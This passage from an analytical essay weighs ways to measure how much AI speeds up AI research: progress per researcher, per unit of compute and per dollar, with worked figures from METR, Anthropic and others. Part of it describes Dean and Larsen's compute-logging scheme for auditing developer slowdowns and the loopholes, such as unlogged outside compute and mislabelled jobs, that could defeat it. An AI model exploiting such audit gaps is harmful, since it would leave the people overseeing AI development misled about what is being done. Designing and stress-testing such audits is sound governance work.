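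Many claims about AI agents are closer to the parallel kind. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee will sit on top of a pyramid of agents. Even if that were true of research, research wouldn't necessarily go ten times as fast.

Greenblatt also distinguishes uplift from how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI, which is easy to mistake for it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but without AI nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not save the company four years of work. The more such jobs people give AI, the more this time comparison overstates uplift.

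Staff surveys often leave it unclear which of these quantities people have in mind. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording excludes jobs like the 800 fixes, at least for respondents who read it carefully. Anthropic suspected that many had not thought about such subtleties and that the true gain was somewhat lower.

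METR (2026) was harsher about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's earlier trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. Greenblatt still thinks a careful survey is one of the best methods available, if the respondents understand exactly what each kind of uplift means. Such a group would not be a representative sample, but a representative sample would be of little use if it misunderstood the questions.

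### Who counts as a researcher?

Measuring uplift means answering a hypothetical question, whereas dividing progress by headcount needs only two recorded numbers, though someone has to decide whom to include. Chan and colleagues leave out staff who build products, features or services on top of existing AI systems, along with business, operations, marketing and legal staff. They want the rest broken down by team and seniority, so that readers can distinguish pretraining researchers from, for example, a trust and safety team.

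The line between product and research is not always clear. Anthropic sells its coding agent, Claude Code, to customers, and its own researchers also use it every day. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, the people who improve it are product staff, even though their work speeds up research. A developer that leaves them out of its researcher count will appear to get more from each researcher than one whose research engineers build the same kind of tool.

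The numerator should cover the same people as the denominator. Anthropic's figures for code per engineer cover its whole codebase, including the code behind its products. If product teams account for most of the growth, readers can learn little about research from these figures.

A developer can raise its progress per researcher without any change in the work by moving staff onto outside contracts. If it has 1,000 researchers, moves 200 of them and stops counting them, the figure rises by 25 percent. Counting full-time equivalents, whoever employs them, would prevent this. But personnel records may cover outside workers less fully than employees, and a developer that buys finished work, such as a set of test problems, may not know how many hours went into it.

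People who occasionally write code distort the average in the other direction. In the chart behind Anthropic's eightfold figure, an active contributor is anyone who has written code in the past twelve months. Suppose that 1,000 engineers used to write 100 lines a day each and now write 800. If 500 salespeople also start writing 50 lines a day each, the average drops to 550, and growth appears to be 5.5-fold. If the salespeople later stop, the figure returns to eightfold once they drop out of the twelve-month window, even though no engineer has become faster. Kwa thinks such shifts are unlikely to have changed the eightfold figure much. A developer could rule them out by publishing the number of contributors next to the average.

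Even a consistent headcount gives equal weight to a new graduate and a leading scientist. Chan and colleagues would therefore also track how performance varies among researchers, using salaries or compute budgets as rough indicators. They suggest that useful AI tools could widen this variation, because some people learn to use them far better than others. An average speedup of 2 might mean that everyone works twice as fast, or that a tenth of the staff work eleven times as fast and the rest work no faster.

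### When compute per person grows

A per-researcher figure attributes gains from extra chips to researchers or the AI tools they use. If research compute triples every year, the 0.45 exponent Kwa uses for compute implies that progress per researcher rises by about 60 percent a year, even with no hiring and no better AI tools.

Growth in compute can quickly raise progress per researcher. Kwa imagines a developer whose compute grows eightfold over two years while its researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Its research then goes 5.1 times as fast. If the number of researchers stays the same, progress per researcher is also 5.1 times as high, but the uplift contributes only a factor of 2 and the added compute contributes the remaining factor of 2.55.

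Hiring without new compute lowers progress per researcher, because each researcher then has fewer chips for experiments. With both exponents at one half, a workforce 3.5 times as large makes research 1.9 times as fast, so progress per researcher falls by almost half. Progress per person can therefore fall, as it did at Anthropic, even if there is a substantial uplift.

Defenders of per-person figures can reply that researcher uplift avoids both distortions, since it holds compute fixed by definition. That is a good reason to prefer uplift to a simple ratio, but uplift can't be calculated from headcount and progress alone. It therefore lacks the main practical advantage of counting people, which is that the records already exist.

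### When staff numbers fall

If AI replaces researchers, the denominator shrinks. A developer that cuts its research staff from 1,000 to 100 while progressing at the same pace has a per-researcher acceleration figure of 10, even though its models improve no faster than before. If it then cuts the staff to 10, the figure rises to 100, and with no researchers left it is undefined.

The tenfold figure can still correctly measure how much AI has multiplied what each remaining researcher achieves. If research compute stays the same, the production function implies that this uplift is 10, because a tenth of the people now supply as much effective labour as all of them did before. The uplift is real, but the developer has used it to save on salaries rather than to speed up research. If compute quadruples over the same period, the per-researcher figure is still 10, but with both exponents at one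 half the uplift is only 2.5, and the extra chips make up for the rest of the missing staff.

Layoffs can raise progress per researcher without any help from AI. If half of the researchers produce 80 percent of the progress and the developer dismisses the other half, progress per researcher rises by 60 percent while total progress falls by 20 percent.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how a per-researcher figure changes when people have little left to do. Two researchers spent about a week on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents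 designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

If the human part took two people one day instead of five, progress per researcher-day was about 21 times as high as before. If it took them half a day, it was 42 times as high. The agents' work is identical in both cases, but the figure doubles because of a few hours that perhaps nobody recorded. As a developer approaches full automation, a per-researcher figure depends more on such details and less on the research.

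So far, frontier developers have mostly been hiring, and they may continue to for some time. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, as long as AI makes people more productive and people are still needed for tasks such as setting research direction. Headcount could therefore hold steady or even rise until late in the process. A fall could also reflect tighter funding or a change of strategy rather than automation. Chan and colleagues would still track headcount, because a sustained fall could be a sign of automation and would leave fewer people to check what the AI systems do.

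## The case for counting per unit of research compute

An AI developer can buy chips faster than it can find good researchers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of its compute goes to research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

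When a figure leaves out the fastest-growing input, buying more of that input can look like acceleration. For example, progress per researcher can rise because a developer added chips. Dividing by research compute removes the gain from the extra chips. Compute is also practical to record, because the software that assigns jobs to chips can log who started each job, which chips it used and for how long.

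If Anthropic's research compute grew fourfold a year, as its total spending did, it was about five times as large in the year to October 2026 as in METR's earlier baseline period. The pace of progress only doubled, so progress per unit of compute would have fallen by about 60 percent. This estimate is rough because spending also depends on prices and includes the cost of serving customers.

Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean that research is going badly. As the easy ideas run out, a developer needs more compute just to keep its old pace. If Anthropic's pace had stayed constant while its compute grew fivefold, its progress per unit of compute would have fallen by 80 percent. A per-compute figure is therefore most useful when compared with its own earlier trend.

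A large purchase of compute can also produce a burst of progress that doesn't last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic may have raised its training compute by an unusual amount for Mythos, which costs about five times as much as earlier models. This would have brought future capabilities forward at a pace the company couldn't sustain. METR's later finding on training compute is evidence against this being the main cause, though it doesn't cover compute used for experiments.

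### How Tadepalli divides the credit

Tadepalli's post of 28 November 2026 doesn't propose a per-compute figure, but it supplies most of the argument for one. It starts from what a company would do if AI made its researchers more productive. Suppose AI multiplies their effective labour by K. They now have K times as many ideas ready to test, so an extra chip is more useful than it was. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, one more unit of compute adds

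$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial C} = 0.45\left(\frac{KL}{C}\right)^{0.55}$$

to the pace of progress. A company that wants the most for its money buys compute until this gain is no longer worth the price. If the price is constant, KL/C has to return to its old value, which means that C also grows K-fold. The pace of progress then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45, or simply K, with labour contributing 55 percent of the growth and compute 45 percent.

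METR credits AI with about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written news site's summary of the post, reports that applying the split to that estimate attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, and leaves 20 percent unexplained.

These percentages are shares of growth measured in logarithms. With K at 4, faster researchers alone would multiply the pace by 2.14, extra compute alone by 1.87, and both together by 4. In ordinary units, AI's share of the increase would be 38 percent if it were counted before the extra compute and 71 percent if it were counted after. In logarithms, its share is 55 percent in either order.

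METR's interviews with staff provide some support. One person described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and another described trying many more experiments at the same time. These remarks are good evidence that researchers wanted more compute, but weaker evidence that they got K times as much. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to add more. Outsiders can't check this explanation because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

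The argument for extra compute is based on an incentive rather than a measurement of Anthropic's research compute. Cotra reasons that before AI contributed much, growth in labour and compute only offset ideas getting harder to find, which kept the pace roughly constant. On that view, extra compute could have raised the pace only if it exceeded the old trend, in which compute has grown fourfold a year since 2023. Spending appears to have jumped recently, from $8.9 billion in two quarters to nearly $10 billion in one, if both totals cover the same costs. But customers used some of the compute this paid for, and some of it was bought at high short-term prices.

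The split also depends on what METR included in its 80 percent. Tadepalli charitably reads METR as crediting AI with the effects of extra research compute, since that compute became useful only once AI had sped up the researchers. If METR had put research compute in the other 20 percent, taking another 36 points away from AI would subtract the effects of that compute twice. The public version of METR's assessment does not show which it did.

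### Rising prices and slow reallocation

The weakest assumption in the calculation, as Tadepalli concedes, is that prices stay constant. Anthropic can get more research compute by buying chips or by taking them away from training and from paying customers. Both are likely to get more expensive as the company does more of them, so it would add less than K times as much compute.

The same production function gives the size of this effect. Suppose the price of the next unit of research compute rises by a factor of r each time the amount of compute doubles, and let ε = log₂ r. Compute then grows by a factor of K^(0.55/(0.55 + ε)), and AI's share of the combined gain from faster researchers and added compute is (0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε). The table uses K = 4, and its last column multiplies AI's share by METR's 80 percent.

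| Price increase per doubling of compute | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 85% | 68% |

By Tadepalli's numbers, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The table gives the same result if the 80 percent is a share of the joint gain. AI's share in the same case is only 64 percent when measured against the whole acceleration, as the 44 percent is.

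The claim that AI's share is below half is much more fragile. Under the formula above, a price increase of 15 percent per doubling is enough to raise AI's share of the whole acceleration to 50 percent. An increase of that size is easy to believe, given the premium Anthropic already pays for short-term compute.

Tadepalli's partial answer is that labour and compute probably replace each other less easily than the formula assumes. A company whose researchers speed up would then badly need more chips and pay more to get them. On this assumption, AI's share of the joint gain stays under 75 percent even if the price quadruples with every doubling. But with an elasticity of substitution of one half, AI still gets half the credit for the whole acceleration if the price rises by only about 30 percent per doubling.

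Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute towards research. Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for 80 percent of the joint gain at constant prices only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. If the best response was to quadruple research compute, a third of that adjustment in logarithmic terms is an increase of about 1.6-fold. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading developers didn't constantly reconsider how they divide their compute. That is a fair point about chips a company already has, but customers wanted those chips too, and new data centres take time to build.

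A labour exponent of 0.9 would also bring AI's share to 72 percent, close to METR's estimate, but Tadepalli considers such an extreme value implausible.

Prices may matter more in future. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than the world's total supply of AI compute because others held much of that supply. Within a few years, the two companies may use so much of it that their growth depends on how fast the world makes chips. A further rise in researcher productivity would then bring in less new compute, so the acceleration would be smaller, but AI would be credited with a larger share of it.

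### Is the extra compute an effect of AI?

Even if everyone agreed on how much compute Anthropic added and why, they could still disagree about whether to attribute the increase to AI. The table below uses the production function to illustrate this choice, for a case where AI multiplies effective labour by 4 and the developer responds by quadrupling its research compute.

| | Old research compute | Four times the research compute |
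|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| With AI help | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Had AI tools never existed, the developer would not have bought the extra chips, and research would go at a speed of 1.0. Compared with that case, AI is responsible for the whole rise to 4.0. Someone who accepts this comparison can count all the added compute as an effect of AI and keep METR's 80 percent.

If the tools stopped working tomorrow, the developer would still have the chips, and the pace would fall only to 1.9. If a government froze research compute at its old level but left the tools alone, the pace would be 2.1. A regulator choosing what to restrict needs the 2.1 figure. Tadepalli argues that the decomposition supports rules that limit research compute, including caps proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That conclusion holds whether or not one calls the extra compute an effect of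 AI, as long as a cap would stop the developer from adding it.

Researcher uplift with compute held fixed corresponds to the rise from 1.0 to 2.1. Comparing the overall pace with that of a world that never had AI tools lets compute respond, and corresponds to the rise from 1.0 to 4.0. Neither comparison is more correct in general, but confusing them causes large errors in the implied uplift. For software progress to be 2.5 times as fast with fixed compute, researchers have to become about 5.3 times as productive (2.5^(1/0.55)). If compute grows in step with their productivity, they need to become only 2.5 times as productive.

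It also matters why Anthropic bought more research compute. Its researchers might have had more experiments to run, or investors and customers might have given it more money to spend. Epoch AI says rapid growth in revenue and funding enabled the expansion at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic earns revenue by selling Claude as a product, which is different from using Claude to speed up research. It would have bought compute with that revenue even if Claude hadn't helped with research, so it makes little sense to count that compute as part of research automation.

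Anthropic's policy leaves the issue open. In Cotra's summary, its threshold excludes a doubling that comes from "acceleration in compute or other inputs", but the wording does not cover cases where automation caused the acceleration in compute.

### Operations, chip-hours and mixed chips

Dividing by research compute requires a unit, such as the chip-hour or the operation. A *chip-hour* is one chip in use for one hour, however much work it does. An *operation* is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Suppose engineers rewrite a program so that the same chips do twice as many useful operations per hour, and progress doubles as a result. Progress per chip-hour then doubles, while progress per operation stays the same.

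Chip-hours are easier to log, and using them counts engineering that gets more operations out of each chip-hour as an improvement in research. Operations are closer to the quantity that scaling laws use, but they are harder to count exactly, and a chip can perform more of them per second when it uses less precise numbers. A developer that switched units between two periods could make an acceleration appear in its figures or hide a real one.

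Most large developers also use several kinds of chip, so they need conversion rates to add up their compute. Suppose a laboratory used 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips last year, and this year uses the same amount plus 50,000 hours on a newer chip. If one new chip counts as two H100s, research compute has doubled. If it counts as three, research compute has grown 2.5-fold. If the pace of progress also doubles, progress per unit of compute is unchanged at the lower rate and falls by 20% at the higher one. No single rate is right for all jobs, because large training runs mostly need fast arithmetic, while running a finished model often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory.

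Deciding which compute to include in the total is harder than choosing the unit. Compute used to serve customers is fairly easy to exclude, except where developers train new models on customers' conversations. A figure meant to measure research productivity should list final training runs separately from experiments, since final runs need no new ideas. Internal inference is even harder to classify because it includes agents that do research, evaluations, and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which are part of training.

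### Dean and Larsen's scheme for logging compute

Dean and Larsen set out the most detailed plan for such accounts in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026). They designed it to verify that a company had slowed its work on more capable models by moving compute elsewhere, but the same records could supply the denominator of an acceleration figure.

In their scheme, each company keeps a database of all its computing jobs, with the chip-hours, chip type and time of each. There are four kinds of job: research and development, serving customers, internal inference, and monitoring. For a research job, the company also records the owner, code and datasets, with links to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started. For internal inference, the company records the model and links to the research jobs the model launched. Auditors could therefore trace an experiment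 back to the agent that started it.

The company next converts all chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and separates capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen define *capabilities compute* as any compute that improves what models can do. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training, and internal inference that supports any of these. A safety experiment that also makes models more capable counts as capabilities work. AI and human reviewers would together classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are hard to place, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as no one can improve capabilities much with compute from outside the category.

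They also count idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks not yet in use. Without this category, a developer would appear to do less research per chip whenever a new data centre opened. In their invented example, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and 7 percent is idle. Another 2 percent serves customers but feeds back into training, so they add it to capabilities research, for a total of 66 percent. In the version with a slowdown, that total falls to 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent.

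Companies would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with their conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the outside auditor could not resolve. They would also describe about 30 projects they had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent. Catching the mistake would still depend on the company describing the project honestly.

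Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under strong pressure to find loopholes. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If errors of that size ran in opposite directions in two successive periods, they would change a growth ratio by at most about 13 percent, which is small for a developer whose compute quadruples every year. The error matters more for small categories. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, it exceeds the entire 4 percent share for non-capabilities research in their example.

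Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen would also distort acceleration figures. A company could do research on outside compute that its log doesn't cover, which would make progress per logged chip-hour look better. It could also classify capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen warn that both can happen without deliberate deception, when staff favour whichever label makes the numbers look good.

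The published categories would be too coarse to measure research productivity, because capabilities compute combines experiments, final training runs and research agents. The underlying database has most of the detail needed to separate them, so a company could publish a finer breakdown without collecting much more data.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking how compute is distributed across research activities. They suggest that a shift towards internal inference could show that AI is taking over more of the work. They consider the metric a promising candidate for confidential reports to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

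Anthropic has published a small part of this information. It estimated that AI-driven work used about 12 percent of its research compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is too short to show a trend. The safety share might be smaller under Dean and Larsen's definition, which excludes any safety work that improved capabilities.

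### Compute efficiency measures something else

A similar-sounding metric, *compute efficiency*, is based on the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model to a given benchmark score takes half as many operations this year as last, compute efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking it for both training and running models.

Compute efficiency belongs in the numerator of an acceleration figure, because ways to train a model with less compute are one of the outputs of research. Suppose a developer halves the compute needed for a fixed score in each of two years, but uses 1,000 units of research compute to do so in the first year and 4,000 in the second. Measured by those gains, progress per unit of research compute fell by three quarters.

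The same caution applies to prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This is the cost of using a model of fixed ability, and cheaper chips can lower it as well as better research, so the decline does not mean that a unit of research compute yields 13 times as much progress each year.

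Compute efficiency has weaknesses even as a numerator. Chan and colleagues point out that scoring 50 percent on a test can come to take much less compute while the best possible score stays at 75 percent. Compute efficiency also combines the effects of better algorithms with those of better data and larger training runs. Some algorithms help more at larger scale. In a comparison they cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM with 10^15 training operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many operations. A developer that merely trained larger models could therefore appear to have discovered something new.

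The estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change certain results nearly tenfold, and that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers could get more reliable estimates by training extra models for comparison, but that would use the compute they are trying to account for.

### When agents run on the same chips

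The most serious problem with a per-compute figure is that AI agents themselves run on research compute, so adding agents raises the denominator. For example, a developer might replace all its researchers with AI agents, using half of its research compute to run them and half for their experiments. If it then doubles its chips, it has twice as many agents and twice as much compute for experiments. If progress also doubles, the per-compute figure is 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0, the same as if nothing had changed.

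A developer with no AI tools would get the same 1.0 by doubling both its researchers and its chips. But the automated developer can double its pace again as soon as more chips arrive, while the other has to find and train another set of researchers. The figure doesn't show that compute can now supply labour, which is the main reason people worry about automated research.

Removing the agents' compute from the denominator doesn't solve this. In the example, compute for experiments has doubled too, so the figure is still 1.0. Removing it would help only if the agents' compute grew faster than compute for experiments, and would give the developer a reason to label as much compute as possible as agent work.

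The per-compute figure responds to automation in its early stages. Suppose a laboratory's human researchers have 100 units of compute for experiments, and it gives 12 of them to agents that double the researchers' effective labour. With Tadepalli's exponents, the pace of research rises by a factor of 2^0.55 × 0.88^0.45, or about 1.38. Total research compute hasn't changed, so the per-compute figure rises by the same factor. If the 12 percent that Anthropic reported for July mostly went to running agents, the company was still at a stage where a per-compute figure could reflect much of the agents' contribution.

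A per-compute figure of 1.0 after full automation is also higher than the figure before it. With a fixed number of human researchers and no AI, doubling research compute multiplies the pace by 2^0.45, or 1.37, which gives a per-compute figure of 0.68. A rise from 0.68 to 1.0 per doubling would be a sign that agents had removed the shortage of labour. To recognise it, though, an analyst would need to know how the developer's progress had responded to extra compute in the past, and to rule out hiring as the cause.

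A defender of the measure could add that 1.0 is the right answer to a narrower question. More copies of the same agent have to be bought, just as more chips for experiments do. If a better model lets the same number of chips do twice as much useful research, the figure rises to 2.0. Progress per unit of research compute can therefore show whether better AI would keep speeding up research after the supply of new chips stopped growing, but not how fast research will go while that supply is still growing.

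## The case for counting per dollar or per combined input

Dividing progress by dollars is attractive mainly because it puts the cost of running research agents in the same total as salaries. A developer that replaces staff with agents therefore can't improve its figure merely by moving costs from one category to another.

Counting per dollar also fits the choice a developer faces. A manager with a million dollars to spend can hire people, run more agents or buy chips for experiments, and wants to know which will bring the most progress.

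Accountants already check many of the spending figures. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got their most reliable wage data from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, which give total spending on staff. For other companies and years, they had to estimate wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Chan and colleagues write that companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and that standard tax definitions of research could make their figures comparable.

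### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring in dollars how well an AI agent can optimise something. Suppose a human expert and an agent each get the same budget to make a program faster. The agent tends to do better at first, because it finds easy improvements cheaply, but it runs out of good ideas sooner. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement, so agents are better value for smaller budgets and people for larger ones.

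METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most prolific contestants told METR that six of their improvements, worth 9.8 percent in total, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the estimates because they were too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

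Six models then worked on the problem alone, each with up to $10,000 for its running costs and experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no gains that held up when measured again. METR found in its own check that the horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
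|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumed human cost tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The horizons also include gains that would not count in the contest. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's to be worth keeping, partly because some changes worked only for the exact target.

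The human cost covers only labour, while experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' spending. This omission matters less than it might seem, because the two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

METR also describes a related measure, the money an agent saves. A sensible developer would use the agent until the next dollar would buy more progress from a person, then switch to human work. If the agent had delivered a 1 percent gain for $500 by that point, it would have saved $2,000 of human work. Neither measure covers people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens.

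An expenditure horizon exists only as long as agents run out of ideas faster than people do. Once agents are better value at every budget, the curves for agents and people never cross, and the horizon is undefined. METR would then describe agents' work as it already describes people's, by the dollar cost of each 1 percent gain. If Opus 4.8 used its whole $10,000, its gains cost about $6,700 per 1 percent, against $2,500 for people. This cost can keep falling after agents overtake people, so the measure would still work in a fully automated laboratory.

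The cost of a 1 percent gain is the inverse of progress per dollar, and a developer could calculate it for all its research. It would need to know how that cost changes without help from AI. In the speedrun, the human cost of a 1 percent gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, but METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, a 1 percent gain cost only about $200 because contestants were importing techniques that others had already developed. METR estimates that an original change takes roughly eight times as much effort per 1 percent gain as a copied one. A developer that mostly copies published ideas would therefore look far more productive per dollar than one that develops its own.

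### Compute's share of research spending

Chan and colleagues propose a simpler use of the same accounts. Their *capital share* is spending on research compute as a percentage of all research spending. A developer that spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on compute has a capital share of 70 percent. The share should rise as agents take over work from people.

The capital share can also rise without any increase in automation. If the same developer adds a $1 billion training run, its capital share goes up to 85 percent. Chan and colleagues mention changes in the price of compute and wasteful use of it as other causes. They suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which can separate spending on agents from spending on training.

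The meaning of a rise in compute's share of the research budget also depends on how easily compute can replace researchers. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, with exponents that add up to 1, a developer that spends efficiently puts a fraction b of its budget into compute, where b is compute's exponent. If chips halve in price, it buys twice as many and spends the same amount. A rise in the share would then mean that b had risen, as it should when work moves from people to chips. But if compute replaces researchers more easily than the formula implies, cheaper chips raise the share without any automation. If it replaces them less easily, cheaper chips lower the share and may hide automation.

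### How prices distort a dollar figure

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $1 billion on research compute, and does not use AI in its research. If the price of compute halves, the same $1 billion buys twice as much. With both exponents at one half, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Progress per dollar therefore rises 41 percent, although AI has contributed nothing and the researchers are no more able.

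Prices for using AI models have fallen much faster than that. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Roodman later estimated the fall at 13-fold a year.

Such a fast decline makes it hard to say how much agent work a developer has bought. If a developer doubles its spending on research agents in a year when the price of work of a given quality falls 13-fold, it buys 26 times as much of that work. The increase in chip-hours might be only two- or threefold. An analyst who puts the factor of 26 in the denominator counts better agents as extra input, which removes most of AI's contribution from the acceleration figure. An analyst who uses chip-hours instead counts the same improvement as higher productivity.

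OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year, twice the $300,000 salary METR assumes for a junior researcher. However, the $2,400 is the list price an outside customer would pay. If half the list price is profit, a day's use costs OpenAI $1,200, the same as a day of the junior researcher's pay. The $2,400 figure would fall if OpenAI cut its prices for customers, even if its researchers used just as much AI.

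Growth in the use of agents is easier to interpret. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson also values this use at the prices customers pay. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That is also about one doubling a month, and list prices can't have affected this figure because it is a share of compute.

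Developers also pay different prices for similar resources. Google designs its own AI chips, while a company that rents chips pays the owner's profit margin as well as the cost of the hardware. Whitfill and Wu used rental prices for every company they studied, even though AI companies buy many of their chips. Renting and buying should cost the same in a competitive market, but Nvidia's dominance makes this market uncompetitive. Whitfill and Wu are somewhat reassured by an Epoch AI paper that found fairly similar results with both ways of pricing chips.

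Much of what researchers earn is company stock. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up only 40 percent of total pay. If a developer pays $1 billion in salaries and $2 billion for compute, labour is 33 percent of the total when only salaries are counted. Under their assumption, total pay would be $2.5 billion, which raises labour's share to 56 percent. Accountants usually value a stock grant on the day the company makes it, so a later rise in the share price can multiply what a researcher earns without changing the recorded cost.

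Wages vary between countries, too. Two developers might make equal progress, each with 1,000 researchers and $400 million of compute. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year in one country and $100,000 in the other, the developers spend $800 million and $500 million, and the second makes 1.6 times as much progress per dollar. The wage gap doesn't affect comparisons of each developer with its own past, as long as relative wages and exchange rates stay the same.

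### From dollars to a combined input

Spending adjusted for price changes measures the resources the money bought. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the growth rate of research effort equals the growth rate of research spending minus that of input prices, with each price weighted by its share of spending. Suppose spending triples while compute gets 30 percent cheaper and wages rise 10 percent. If two thirds of the money goes to compute, input prices fall by about 19 percent, and the developer has 3.7 times the resources rather than three times.

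Cunningham and colleagues write that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. They ask developers to publish their yearly research spending and their own price index.

An analyst who has counts of researchers and chips can calculate the combined input, L^a × C^b, without using prices. Public figures allow a rough calculation for Anthropic. Between METR's two periods, the company's average workforce grew about 3.5-fold, and its compute grew about fivefold if it followed the trend in spending. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the combined input grew 4.1-fold. The pace of progress doubled, so progress per unit of combined input fell to 0.49 of its earlier level. The choice of exponents makes little difference because staff and compute grew at similar rates. Exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute give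 0.51, and 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.45.

Some fall in progress per unit of combined input was to be expected as the easy ideas ran out. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing threefold a year, so a steady pace took three times as much effort each year. At that rate, keeping pace would have required about 3.8 times as much effort in METR's second period as in its first, and progress per unit of combined input would have fallen to 0.26 of its earlier level. It actually fell to 0.49, which is 1.9 times as high.

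By this calculation, Anthropic's staff and compute grew only slightly faster than needed to maintain the old pace, and something else caused nearly all of the doubling. AI is the obvious candidate, though a run of good ideas would have the same effect. The staff and compute figures are crude, and Cunningham and colleagues chose threefold growth in effort without knowing how developers divide their spending. If Anthropic's research compute in fact grew tenfold, the factor of 1.9 drops to 1.4.

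### Cost shares as exponents

The exponents don't have to be guesses. Hiring 1 percent more researchers costs 1 percent of the wage bill and raises the pace of progress by about a percent, where a is the labour exponent. Buying 1 percent more compute costs 1 percent of the compute bill and raises the pace by about b percent. A developer that spends efficiently gets the same benefit from the last dollar in both places, because otherwise it would move money from one to the other. Therefore

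$$\frac{a}{\text{wage bill}} = \frac{b}{\text{compute bill}}$$

If the exponents a and b add up to 1, each equals its input's share of spending. Davidson's speed-up calculator likewise weights growth in the number of researchers by labour's share of software research.

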